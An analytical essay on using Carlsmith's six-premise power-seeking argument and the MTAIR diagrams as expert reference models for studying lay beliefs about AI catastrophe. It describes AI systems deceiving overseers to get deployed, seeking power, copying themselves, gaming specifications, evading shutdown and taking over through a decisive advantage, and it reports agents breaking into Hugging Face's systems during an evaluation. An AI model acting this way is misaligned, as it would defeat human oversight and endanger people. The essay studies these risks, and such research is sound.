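# Causal decompositions of AI catastrophe as expert reference models for studying lay beliefs

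## What an expert reference model is and what it must do

An expert reference model is a diagram of what experts believe causes or prevents a harm. Researchers in risk communication, the study of how to give people the information they need to make decisions about hazards, use these diagrams as a standard for assessing lay mental models. A lay mental model is the set of beliefs a non-expert uses to explain how a risk arises and what would reduce it. The researchers interview members of the public, compare each person's beliefs with the diagram, and look for what is missing or mistaken. They have done this for radon in homes, climate change, HIV, floods and dozens of other hazards.

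The field as a whole has not yet accepted any expert reference model for AI catastrophe. AI catastrophe means harm on the largest scale from artificial intelligence, up to and including existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, through extinction or permanent loss of control. Experts have, however, broken the route to such an event into parts in several ways. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote an argument in six premises, a group of collaborators drew the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) diagrams, and others have produced fault trees and flowcharts. Whether any of these can serve as a reference model depends on what such a model must do, and those requirements come from a method about thirty years old.

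### The mental-models approach

A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method, and four of its members, including M. Granger Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, set it out in the handbook *Risk Communication* (2002). In the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, they object that communicators usually ask technical experts what people should be told, then send the draft to a committee for approval. A good message covers what people need to know but do not already know, and communicators cannot learn that from experts alone.

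The researchers first draw what experts know as an influence diagram, in which nodes stand for factors, events or decisions and arrows show which of them influence which others. Next they hold open-ended interviews, in which people talk about the hazard in their own words while the interviewer works through the topics of the diagram. They then use a questionnaire to find out how common the beliefs from the interviews are in a larger sample. Based on the gaps and errors they find, they write a message and test it on readers. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) tested readers by having them think aloud as they read, solve problems, and answer true-false questions. In *Designing Risk Communications*, Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) had applied the same approach to the content and organisation of brochures about radon.

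According to the handbook's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, no single expert needs to know everything in an expert model, and building one can force the participating experts to think systematically about the structure of their field. The model also leaves out most of what they know. Researchers first settle which decisions the message should inform, then use those decisions to choose what goes into the diagram.

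The expert model can also be corrected. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) describe a version of the method in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*. Researchers consult the audience about its goals and options before drawing the expert model, and later comparison with the lay model can lead them to revise either one. In their example, Kenyan farmers had rejected a chemical dip that would have made poultry carcasses safer. The experts had not known that consumers feared the chemicals and did not want to buy the treated birds. When interviews reveal a factor like that, the researchers add it to the expert model and, if necessary, recruit a scientist who understands it.

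### Nodes, arrows and a lay statement

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer, makes a convenient example. Five nodes are enough for a toy version:

```
radon in the soil -------+
                         +--> radon in indoor air --+
decision to ventilate ---+                          +--> lung cancer
smoking --------------------------------------------+
```

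Each node represents something that can vary, and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. More radon in the soil raises the level indoors, ventilation lowers it, and both indoor radon and smoking raise the chance of cancer. Missing arrows also matter. There is none from smoking to indoor radon, because quitting smoking doesn't change the radon level.

Suppose an interviewee says that a family whose house has radon may as well move. A coder would place the remark at the arrow from ventilation to indoor air and note that the speaker does not believe in that link. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that interviewees thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic material on a waste site, when a householder can readily deal with it. A remark that smokers have more to fear from radon would match the arrow from smoking to lung cancer.

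The person who blames old uranium mines is harder to place on the diagram. Ann Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, found that some people think radon exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, whereas for most people it comes mainly from gas in the soil. The toy diagram has no node for mine waste. Experts could add one as a minor source, but then the diagram would no longer reveal that the person overestimates this source, because its arrows don't show how much each source contributes.

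### Two readings of an arrow

The arrows in the diagram above are causal, but arrows in influence diagrams need not be. The decision analysts who invented influence diagrams, Howard and Matheson, wanted a notation for people who do not follow formal mathematics (*Influence Diagrams*, circa 1980, reprinted in *Decision Analysis* in 2005). According to the appendix on influence diagrams in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, an arrow means only that knowledge of one uncertain event is relevant to knowledge of another, which is why Howard now prefers the word "relevance" to "influence".

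Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, set out the procedure for drawing these arrows, and it makes the point plainer. The analyst asks a decision maker to put the uncertain variables in an order, x₁ to xₙ. For each variable xᵢ, the decision maker then picks out the earlier variables and the decisions that help to predict it. These are its parents, Pa(xᵢ), and given the parents everything else that came earlier adds nothing:

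P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, D) = P(xᵢ | Pa(xᵢ)),

where D stands for the decisions. Arrows run from the parents to xᵢ. Nothing in the condition concerns what would happen if somebody changed a parent. Add a radon test kit to the toy diagram, list the kit's reading before the gas, and an arrow will run from the reading to the gas. As a piece of evidence it is impeccable, but nobody can clean the air by altering the number on the kit.

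Such an arrow is inferential, meaning that learning about the first factor should change one's estimate of the second. A causal arrow represents the stronger claim that changing the first factor would change the second. Which advice to give depends on which kind of arrow applies. Heckerman and Shachter point out that if smoking causes lung cancer, a person who starts smoking raises her chance of the disease. If instead a gene caused both the cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers would still get lung cancer more often than other people, but starting to smoke would not raise anyone's risk.

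Ordinary influence diagrams can suggest a causal effect that doesn't exist or omit one that does. In one of Heckerman and Shachter's simplified examples, a person's genotype affects both lung cancer and heart health. If the diagram omits the genotype, it needs an arrow between the two diseases, which creates a path from smoking to the heart even though smoking doesn't harm the heart in the example. In their other example, a person bets on a fair coin. Her chance of winning is one half whichever side she backs, so a diagram that omits the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win, even though her bet determines whether she wins on a given toss.

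Their remedy is to define cause in terms of decisions. A set of variables C causes x, relative to the decisions D, if D can change x, D makes no further difference to x once the state of C is given, and no smaller set meets that second condition. In a causal influence diagram, every node's parents meet the second condition, so the decisions affect a node only through its parents. Causes therefore depend on what somebody could choose to do. For example, genotype counts as a cause of lung cancer only if gene-altering therapy is among the options.

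The handbook falls somewhere between the two readings. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* adopts the influence diagram from decision analysis as a convenient way to summarise information about uncertain decisions, which is neutral about cause. But the preface of *Risk Communication* bases the method partly on the natural science of how risks arise and how people control them, which is causal. More than twenty years later, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff define the arrow inferentially, as marking where "knowing one factor", such as age, should influence predictions of another, such as severe COVID-19. Yet communicators mostly want to explain how a harm comes about and what would prevent it, and Bostrom describes what experts contribute as a "causal account" of a hazardous process. The method therefore uses an inferential tool for a largely causal purpose. This causes little trouble with radon,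 because the physics is familiar enough to keep anyone from drawing the test-kit arrow. With AI, it is easy to mistake evidence of a danger for its cause. For example, an expert who hears that a laboratory has doubled its security staff may raise her estimate that its newest model is dangerous, even though the extra guards did not make it dangerous.

### Three pathways to catastrophe

A pathway is one route through a diagram from a starting condition to catastrophe. Three kinds matter for AI.

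In a misalignment pathway, AI systems pursue objectives their developers did not intend. For example, a system might learn to deceive the people who oversee it and then act to stop them from switching it off.

In a misuse pathway, people deliberately use AI to do great harm. The system may work as designed, for example when a terrorist group uses a model to help build a biological weapon.

In a structural pathway, competition, incentives or dependence produce the harm without any single failure or culprit. For example, companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals have done so, until people can no longer take back control.

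### Six requirements

The handbook's authors tell readers to treat it as a field guide rather than a cookbook, and Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, have adapted the method to emerging technologies. AI catastrophe calls for some adapting too. A reference model for it should meet six requirements:

1. It covers the main pathways.
2. Its arrows can bear a causal reading.
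3. It contains things people can act on.
4. Experts who disagree can accept its structure.
5. Researchers can code interview statements to its nodes.
6. Researchers can use it without agreed probabilities.

The requirements that an expert reference model support action and coding, and a general requirement for coverage, come from the method itself. The requirements that the model be causal, acceptable to rival experts and independent of probabilities are inferences from what the method needs when the hazard is AI.

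Coverage comes first because researchers judge lay beliefs against what the diagram contains. If it covered only misalignment, an interviewee who talked at length about terrorists and viruses would seem to have missed the subject. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff want a model that pools several sciences, since any one scientist knows only some of what a decision maker needs, and they would add whatever the interviews bring up. Those additions depend on interviewees raising the missing factor unprompted, because an interviewer who follows the diagram will not ask about it. Treating the three pathways above as the main ones is a judgement about AI that the method's developers did not make. Structural pathways are also hard to draw. Competition forms a loop, with each company speeding up because the others have, and traditional influence diagrams forbid loops. Lumina's *Simple influence diagram* gives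 the example of a marketing budget that raises market share, which raises revenue, which raises the marketing budget. Lumina's own software, Analytica, accepts such a loop only if it includes a time lag.

The arrows in an expert reference model should be causal, even though the method's own definition of them is looser, because people choose remedies by their causal beliefs. Bostrom cites the apparently common idea that eliminating spray cans would substantially reduce global warming, and notes that such misconceptions sometimes lead people to support measures that do not work. A coder can call the idea a mistake only if the expert diagram shows which factors affect which others. If arrows showed only relevance, the diagram could link two factors that share a hidden cause, and a lay person who proposed to change the second by acting on the first would pass as well informed.

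The requirement about action follows from the rule that decisions determine what the model contains. Bostrom adds that people who learn how severe a risk is without learning how to control it may only worry more. Heckerman and Shachter reach a similar conclusion from theory, since by their definition nothing has a cause until somebody has a choice. For radon, the householder makes that choice, but a lay person worried about AI catastrophe can do little at home and can mostly help as a citizen, such as by backing a law or a candidate. The handbook's preface expressly includes risks that people face as citizens. A model of AI catastrophe would therefore need nodes for what governments and laboratories can decide, because citizens try to influence those decisions.

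Bostrom cites Barke and Jenkins-Smith, who found that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and that scientists at universities saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants. People can disagree in this way about the size of a risk and still agree on how the harm would come about. But if AI experts disagree about the causal arrows themselves, a researcher who adopts one camp's diagram will in effect be measuring how closely the public agrees with that camp. Bostrom acknowledges that a misconception is not always easy to tell from a disagreement. Her example is people who believed they could feel the electric and magnetic fields of power lines. Physics could more or less settle that case, because fields strong enough to feel rarely occur in daily life. AI catastrophe has no comparable body of measurements. Heckerman and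 Shachter allow two people to hold rival causal diagrams and call both "correct", provided that each acts consistently with her own. That criterion is adequate for one person's decision, but not for a standard against which researchers mark other people's beliefs.

Comparing lay beliefs with the expert model depends on coding what interviewees say against the model's nodes. Decision analysts have a useful check for whether a node is defined precisely enough, called the clarity test. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who could see the past, present and future could tell which state it is in. "Cardiovascular status" fails until somebody specifies a measurement and a date. "Loss of control over AI" fails for the same reason, and two coders would probably disagree about which remarks belonged to it. A node must also correspond to something an ordinary interviewee might mention, which passing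 the test doesn't guarantee.

A complete influence diagram, as decision analysts define it, has a probability distribution at every node. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate these distributions, so experts can offer only their degrees of confidence. If the model made sense only with the numbers filled in, every disagreement about them would call it into question. But causal accounts without numbers cannot tell people which of several real risks is more serious, which is why Bostrom calls causal accounts necessary but insufficient for making policy. This is a larger version of the problem with the uranium mines. A researcher using a diagram without probabilities can find out whether someone has thought of misuse at all, but not whether that person worries about it too much or too little.

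## Carlsmith's six-premise argument as a reference model

Carlsmith's argument is a natural candidate to try first because it already breaks one route to catastrophe into explicit steps. It is a premise chain, in which readers judge each step assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to set out what he saw as the core reason to worry about misaligned AI. He chose 2070 as a deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

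Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong objectives would often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

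The table lists the six premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 credence (degree of confidence) in each. The last column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise, by 2070 | Assumes | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
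| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage in total | 1–3 | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
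| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the product the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expected testing to expose many of the circumstances in which it would. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

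### The estimate and its revisions

The 2021 figure of about 5 percent is now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith called it unstable even then. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

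Carlsmith doesn't say in that note which premises had changed, and for a reference model this matters more than the total. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent would bring the product to about 10 percent. The first change would mean he had become more pessimistic about engineering, and the second that he had become more pessimistic about whether people can stop a problem once it has started. A reader can't tell from the new total alone which of his causal beliefs changed.

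The same goes for a later figure. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He did not tie this figure to 2070 or to the six premises, so it isn't strictly an update of the 2021 estimate.

### The chain as a diagram

Drawn as a diagram, the argument looks like this:

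```
1  APS systems are feasible
        |
        v   given 1
2  strong incentives to build them
        |
        v   given 1-2
3  safe systems are much harder to build
        |
        v   given 1-3
4  deployed systems seek power, with great harm
        |
        v   given 1-4
5  nearly all of humanity loses power for good
        |
        v   given 1-5
6  this is an existential catastrophe
```

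It is tempting to read these arrows as causes. What they actually represent is a rule for multiplying probabilities:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5),

where the bar means "given". The rule holds for any six claims in any order. Carlsmith could have started with the probability of strong incentives and then asked how likely APS systems were to be feasible given those incentives. If his beliefs were consistent, he would have reached the same 52 percent for the two together. A causal arrow can't be turned round like that. In this case the causal arrow may even run against the drawing, since companies that expect large profits pay for the research that makes the systems feasible.

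The drawing also leaves out arrows. Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones, so a faithful influence diagram would need fifteen arrows, one between every pair of premises. In the radon diagram, the missing arrow from smoking to indoor radon ruled out a connection. A diagram with all fifteen arrows rules out no connections, so no lay belief about how two of the premises are connected could conflict with it.

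The links in the chain also differ in kind. Premise 1 is a precondition for premise 4, because a system has to be possible to build before anyone can deploy it. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering problems. Incentives affect its probability partly because it refers to systems that are "attractive" to deploy. In a shorter version of the argument that doesn't assume strong incentives, Carlsmith lowered his probability for this premise from 40 to 35 percent because fewer unsafe systems would then be attractive enough to deploy. Premise 6 states that disempowerment would itself be a catastrophe, not that it would cause one.

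### Turning premise 4 into nodes

Carlsmith discusses competition between developers, deception by AI systems, early warnings and weak correction at length, but none of these causes is a premise, so a researcher who wants a reference model has to extract them from his prose. For premise 4, for example, he spends a whole section on why anyone would deploy a system that goes on to seek power. He also draws a diagram of the decision, in which developers' beliefs about a system's safety determine how they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of releasing it.

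The first step is to define the outcome. "Over $1 trillion of damage" nearly passes the clarity test, because an observer with enough information could add up the losses. It is much harder to check whether the damage resulted from problems with the systems' objectives, and an interviewee is unlikely to make that distinction. The outcome node can therefore be "harmful power-seeking by deployed systems", with the trillion-dollar threshold in the coding instructions.

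Next, the researcher goes through the text for claims that changing one thing would change another. Carlsmith argues, for example, that developers who would otherwise have spent longer on safety may accept more risk when they fear losing their place in a race. That gives two arrows from competition, one to testing and one to deployment. He also argues that a system whose objectives are served by being deployed has a reason to behave well in tests. That gives an arrow from objectives to deception and another from deception to the developers' trust. A small version of the result looks like this:

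```
competition --------------+
   |                      |
   v                      v
testing --> trust --> deployment --> power-seeking
             ^ ^                        ^     ^
             | |                        |     |
             | +-- deception <-- objectives   |
             |                                |
       warning shots ------------------> correction
```

"Warning shots" is Carlsmith's term for misaligned power-seeking in systems still weak enough for people to stop. "Correction" covers whatever people do to notice power-seeking and end it. Unlike the premises, these nodes correspond to things that members of the public might say. The remarks below are invented, but a coder could place each of them:

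| Arrow | Carlsmith's claim | A matching remark |
|---|---|---|
| competition → deployment | Developers release risky systems to keep up with rivals | "If we don't do it, somebody else will" |
| deception → trust | A system may behave well in tests so that people deploy it | "It could just pretend to be nice" |
| warning shots → correction | Frightening failures can lead to recalls, laws and treaties | "Nothing will change until there's a disaster" |
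| correction → power-seeking | People can stop some systems easily and others only at great cost | "You can always pull the plug" |

The last remark shows why the arrows need an explanation. The speaker has the right arrow but may be overestimating its strength, which the diagram alone can't show. Carlsmith agrees that correction may be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correction is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

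Warning shots also show why the type of arrow matters. An expert who learns of one should raise their estimate for premise 4 through an inferential arrow, because the incident is evidence that current methods produce misaligned systems. The incident may also make premise 4 less likely to come true through a causal arrow, by leading developers to test more carefully or governments to step in. A premise chain has only one number for premise 4, so it can't record these two effects separately.

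Carlsmith doubts that warning shots will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting whether people would catch an attempt to seek power, so warning shots could become rarer even though the underlying problem remains. Developers might then wrongly conclude that they had solved it. A fuller diagram would need an arrow from capability to the number of warning shots, and its coding notes should explain that a lack of warning shots can lead people to trust unsafe systems.

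Another complication in the conversion is that a cause can affect more than one premise. Competition affects whether unsafe systems are attractive to deploy (premise 3), whether anyone deploys them (premise 4) and whether cautious developers can fix them (premise 5). Correction matters both before and after the damage reaches a trillion dollars. Converting each premise separately and combining the results would produce several copies of the same node, so the researcher has to merge them.

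The diagram also puts competition inside a single node, although competition is a loop. Carlsmith's later *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a reason to split that node. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his made-up numbers, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, so you may well prefer to hold back too. The pressure to deploy therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. "Expectation that rivals will rush" should be its own node, especially since governments could change that expectation through agreements and inspections.

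### What Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith explicitly limits the argument to misaligned power-seeking. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which excludes much of the misuse pathway. He also leaves out misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any system seeking power.

Even for power-seeking catastrophe alone, the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen when one of the premises is false. A system that nobody found attractive to deploy might escape from a laboratory. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith thought that cases like these would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his 5 percent. They matter for a reference model because an interviewee who describes an accidental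 escape has described a route that Carlsmith accepts, but a coder working from the six premises would have no category for it.

The catastrophes outside his subject could matter much more. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses a different decomposition that aims to cover every kind of AI-driven catastrophe. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, arrives by 2070, it gives about a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and about 12 percent for all AGI-related catastrophes. Carlsmith's numbers imply a similar risk from loss of control, about 8 percent once APS systems are feasible. These estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event, but if the essay's split is even roughly right, a model built only from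 Carlsmith's premises would miss about half of the risk.

### Why premise 6 is largely a value judgement

Carlsmith gives his highest credence to premise 6, that losing power to AI would destroy most of the value of humanity's future, though he says he hadn't thought about it very much. Whether the premise holds depends partly on what the AI systems would then do. Some people expect all sufficiently intelligent systems to converge on similar, good objectives. Carlsmith finds it implausible that they would do so simply because those objectives are right, but he finds other arguments for convergence harder to assess.

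Even if everyone agreed on what the systems would do, they would still have to decide how good that future was. If the systems were conscious and enjoyed their lives, someone who values happiness wherever it occurs might see much less of a loss than someone who thinks human self-government matters in itself. Carlsmith doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right course, but he wants people to choose it deliberately rather than have it forced on them.

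Experts can't correct these value judgments. If an interviewee says that machines might run the world better than we do, a coder can compare what she expects the machines to want with what experts expect, but can't mark her values as a misconception. The causal part of a reference model should therefore end at disempowerment, and the interviewer should ask separately how bad people think disempowerment would be.

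### Evidence for the premises

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, made an early attempt to review the evidence for an argument of this kind. She reviewed published work, assembled a database of examples and interviewed six AI researchers, none of whom were sceptical about existential risk. She divided the argument into her own claims and then matched them to Carlsmith's premises. None of her claims matches premise 2, on incentives, and she systematically reviewed only those that match premises 3 and 4.

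For premise 3, Hadshar considered two ways in which a system could end up with the wrong objective. One is specification gaming, where a system does what its designers literally asked for rather than what they meant. An agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game scored more points by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, than it would have by finishing the race. In a more serious case, a healthcare screening system predicted the cost of patients' care. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than they were. Hadshar judged the evidence for specification gaming strong, though she found no catastrophic example.

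The other is goal misgeneralization, where a system learns an objective that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. Researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. In new mazes, the agent went to that corner instead of the cheese. Hadshar considered this evidence weak. All her examples came from demonstrations, and because researchers could observe only a system's behavior, they could not be sure what goal it had learned, or whether it had one.

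For power-seeking (premise 4), the theoretical evidence was much stronger than the empirical evidence. Researchers had proved that, in certain idealised settings and for most objectives, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which tends to mean gaining power. Language models had given answers that indicated a willingness to acquire resources, but Hadshar noted that the models might just be imitating their training text. She found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

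Her claims are easier to support than the premises they match. The boat shows that a system can pursue the wrong objective. Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. The boat doesn't support that claim, because nobody would want to deploy it. Carlsmith makes the same point about house-cleaning robots. If developers can't give them the right objectives, we should expect trouble making profitable robots, not a lot of robots killing people's cats. Evidence for premise 3 would have to come from systems that look good enough to sell and still go wrong.

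Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is closer to what the premises require. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may be the kind of real-world example that Hadshar could not find. It lends some support to premise 1, because such a break-in takes planning and Carlsmith counts hacking among the tasks that bring power. To qualify as APS systems, however, the agents would have to be better than the best humans at such a task and also understand what they could gain from power. The incident is also relevant to premise 4, because Carlsmith gives unauthorised access to resources as an example of a warning shot, but that premise requires deployed systems and damage on a far larger scale.

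The best recent evidence for premise 2 is that several companies are aiming to build superintelligence. Writing about them in late 2025, Carlsmith called the commercial and geopolitical pressure they were under unprecedented, and said the only defensible reason for any of them to try was that somebody else would do it anyway. The companies' efforts are strong evidence of an incentive to build very capable systems, but weaker evidence that those systems must be planners with strategic awareness. Carlsmith's doubt about premise 2 in 2021 was that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead.

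Premise 3 rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. After spending much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, Carlsmith concluded that no developer had an adequate one. The plan came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working through it had made him more pessimistic. His conclusion supports the claim that safety is hard, but it doesn't show whether building a safe system is much harder than building one that merely looks safe. Carlsmith is also only one expert, and he says he mostly talks to people who share his concern.

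### How the argument scores

The scores below are judgements, and the right-hand column assumes that researchers convert all the premises in the way shown for premise 4.

| Requirement | Six premises | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main pathways | No | No |
| Arrows can bear a causal reading | No | Mostly |
| Contains things people can act on | Hardly | Yes |
| Rival experts can accept the structure | Partly | Untested |
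| Coders can match statements to nodes | Poorly | Fairly well |
| Works without agreed probabilities | Partly | Yes |

Conversion doesn't broaden the coverage, because Carlsmith's prose is also about misalignment. It discusses competition, but as a reason developers deploy misaligned systems. A terrorist attack using a virus would still be missing, and so would a structural catastrophe in which every system did what its owner wanted.

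Carlsmith says outright that he isn't considering what anyone could do to lower the risk. But the converted diagram includes testing, deployment and correction, all of which laws can affect, and in his later essay he suggests decisions that could be added at these steps. For example, citizens could support or oppose a law he favors, which would bar companies from development that could kill everyone unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

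It is harder to say whether rival experts would accept the structure. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, have given their own probabilities for the six premises, so people can use the chain without sharing Carlsmith's level of worry. But giving a probability for a premise commits someone to much less than accepting an account of what causes it. Carlsmith also warns that his wording is imprecise, so two people who disagree about a premise may have different things in mind. The converted diagram would expose such differences, and fewer experts might accept it as a result.

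A researcher can delete Carlsmith's percentages and still ask people whether they believe each premise. But Carlsmith divided the argument to match his main uncertainties, and he acknowledges the concern that the number of steps can bias the final estimate. The converted nodes don't depend on that division. A coder can record that someone believes competition leads to careless releases without knowing how likely competition or careless releases are.

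## Collaborative diagrams of AI risk as reference models

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project provides a ready-made diagram of nodes and arrows, whereas a researcher has to extract Carlsmith's causes from his prose. MTAIR also covers more topics, because its contributors wanted to map a whole debate rather than defend one argument. Most of the difficulties in using it as a reference model arise because it maps the debate about a hazard rather than the hazard itself.

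### From a map of disagreements to MTAIR

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) drew the diagram from which MTAIR grew, to help AI safety researchers find out where they disagreed. They discuss fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question, such as whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent with goals, whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and whether small problems could add up to a catastrophe as people come to rely on AI. Arrows connect the hypotheses with each other and with scenarios and approaches to safety research. Eight other researchers commented on drafts.

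Cottier and Shah left out important premises that their colleagues did not dispute. One was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Leaving out such premises makes sense in a guide to a dispute, but a reference model needs the points on which experts agree. If an interviewee says that a machine clever enough to outwit us would be too wise to harm us, she is denying something these experts take for granted, and Cottier and Shah's map has no node for it.

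The missing arrows are hard to interpret too because, unlike in the radon diagram, an arrow may have been left out only to save room. A reader of *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* asked why one arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people losing out economically, and suggested a different target for it. The person who replied, a few months after the diagram was drawn, was no longer certain of the original reason, but said the suggested link seemed too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

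Cottier then joined a larger team under Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and a charitable fund and volunteers kept the work going. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a series of posts on the model, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed. The team based the model's structure on a literature review, its own understanding and comments from outside researchers, including Shah. Much of the literature was blog posts and online debates, such as a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI would improve explosively.

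The team built the model in Analytica, Lumina's modelling software. Ovals and rounded boxes stand for hypotheses and other variables. Boxes with bold outlines are modules, which open into their own diagrams, and small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. The software sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between modules because one contains a copy of a node from the other, although the influence runs only one way. A coder who didn't know this would mistake these arrows for feedback loops.

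### The top-level diagram

The inputs, on the left, cover progress in hardware, progress in AI and what it still requires, neuroscience, and the race to build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that could do nearly all the mental work people are paid for. Another input consists of analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, drawn from areas such as human evolution.

These feed into modules about how and when HLMI might arrive. The takeoff modules cover how quickly AI would keep improving after that and whether it would improve in sudden jumps. Another module covers mesa-optimisation, in which a training process produces a system that pursues goals of its own. Natural selection is the usual precedent. It favoured reproduction but produced people who pursue pleasure even when that gets in the way of having children.

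Safety research agendas run along the top of the diagram, with arrows to the parts of the model they might improve. For example, if they succeed, one agenda might make AI systems easier to correct and another might give AI systems the right objectives from the start.

The two failure modes are at the bottom right. In Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI, one system or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can overcome all opposition. Loss of Control covers catastrophes in which nobody gains such a lead. Both represent points of no return rather than the catastrophes that follow, because the team thought those could take too many forms to model in detail.

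### The decisive-advantage branch

The branch that ends in Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI starts from three questions: whether the AI is misaligned, whether it seeks influence, and whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage.

In the model, HLMI is misaligned if it arrives, nobody has aligned it in advance, and people fail to correct course afterwards. Correction should be possible if the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people change it. Otherwise, correction depends on whether people notice the misbehaviour and how long they have to respond. Deception makes misbehaviour harder to notice, and rapid progress leaves less time to respond.

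Influence-seeking closely resembles Carlsmith's power-seeking. In the model, influence-seeking is more likely if power helps with a wide range of goals, as Carlsmith argues, and if HLMI behaves like an agent with goals. Deception also contributes. The model includes a node for comparisons with organisms, companies and states, which seek influence to varying degrees.

A project that builds HLMI, such as a company team or a state laboratory, may gain a decisive advantage before it has competitors, by overtaking them, or as part of a coalition. Governments, laws and other AI systems may stop it. The modelers were very unsure how large a lead a project would need. It might need less than half of the economy, since Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, without first owning that much. As an upper bound, the model assumes that a project with more than half of world output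 has already won. Suppose a project produces a thousandth of world output and doubles in size relative to everyone else every two months (both numbers are invented). It would need about ten doublings (log₂ 999 ≈ 10), or twenty months, to match the rest of the world. If its lead over its rivals is longer than twenty months, the model counts an economic takeover.

A simplified version of the branch looks like this:

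```
fast progress ---------+
                       +--> no course correction --+
deceptive alignment ---+                           +--> misaligned AI ----+
   |                       no advance alignment ---+                      |
   |                                                                      +--> catastrophe
   +--> influence-seeking --> tries for advantage --+                     |

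+--> gains advantage -+
fast growth, weak governance --> could gain it -----+
```

The last two joins on the right are ANDs. A project gains the advantage only if it could do so and tries to, and catastrophe follows only if the project is also misaligned. In the full model, people can supply either missing condition, by directing an obedient system to take over or by having destructive aims themselves.

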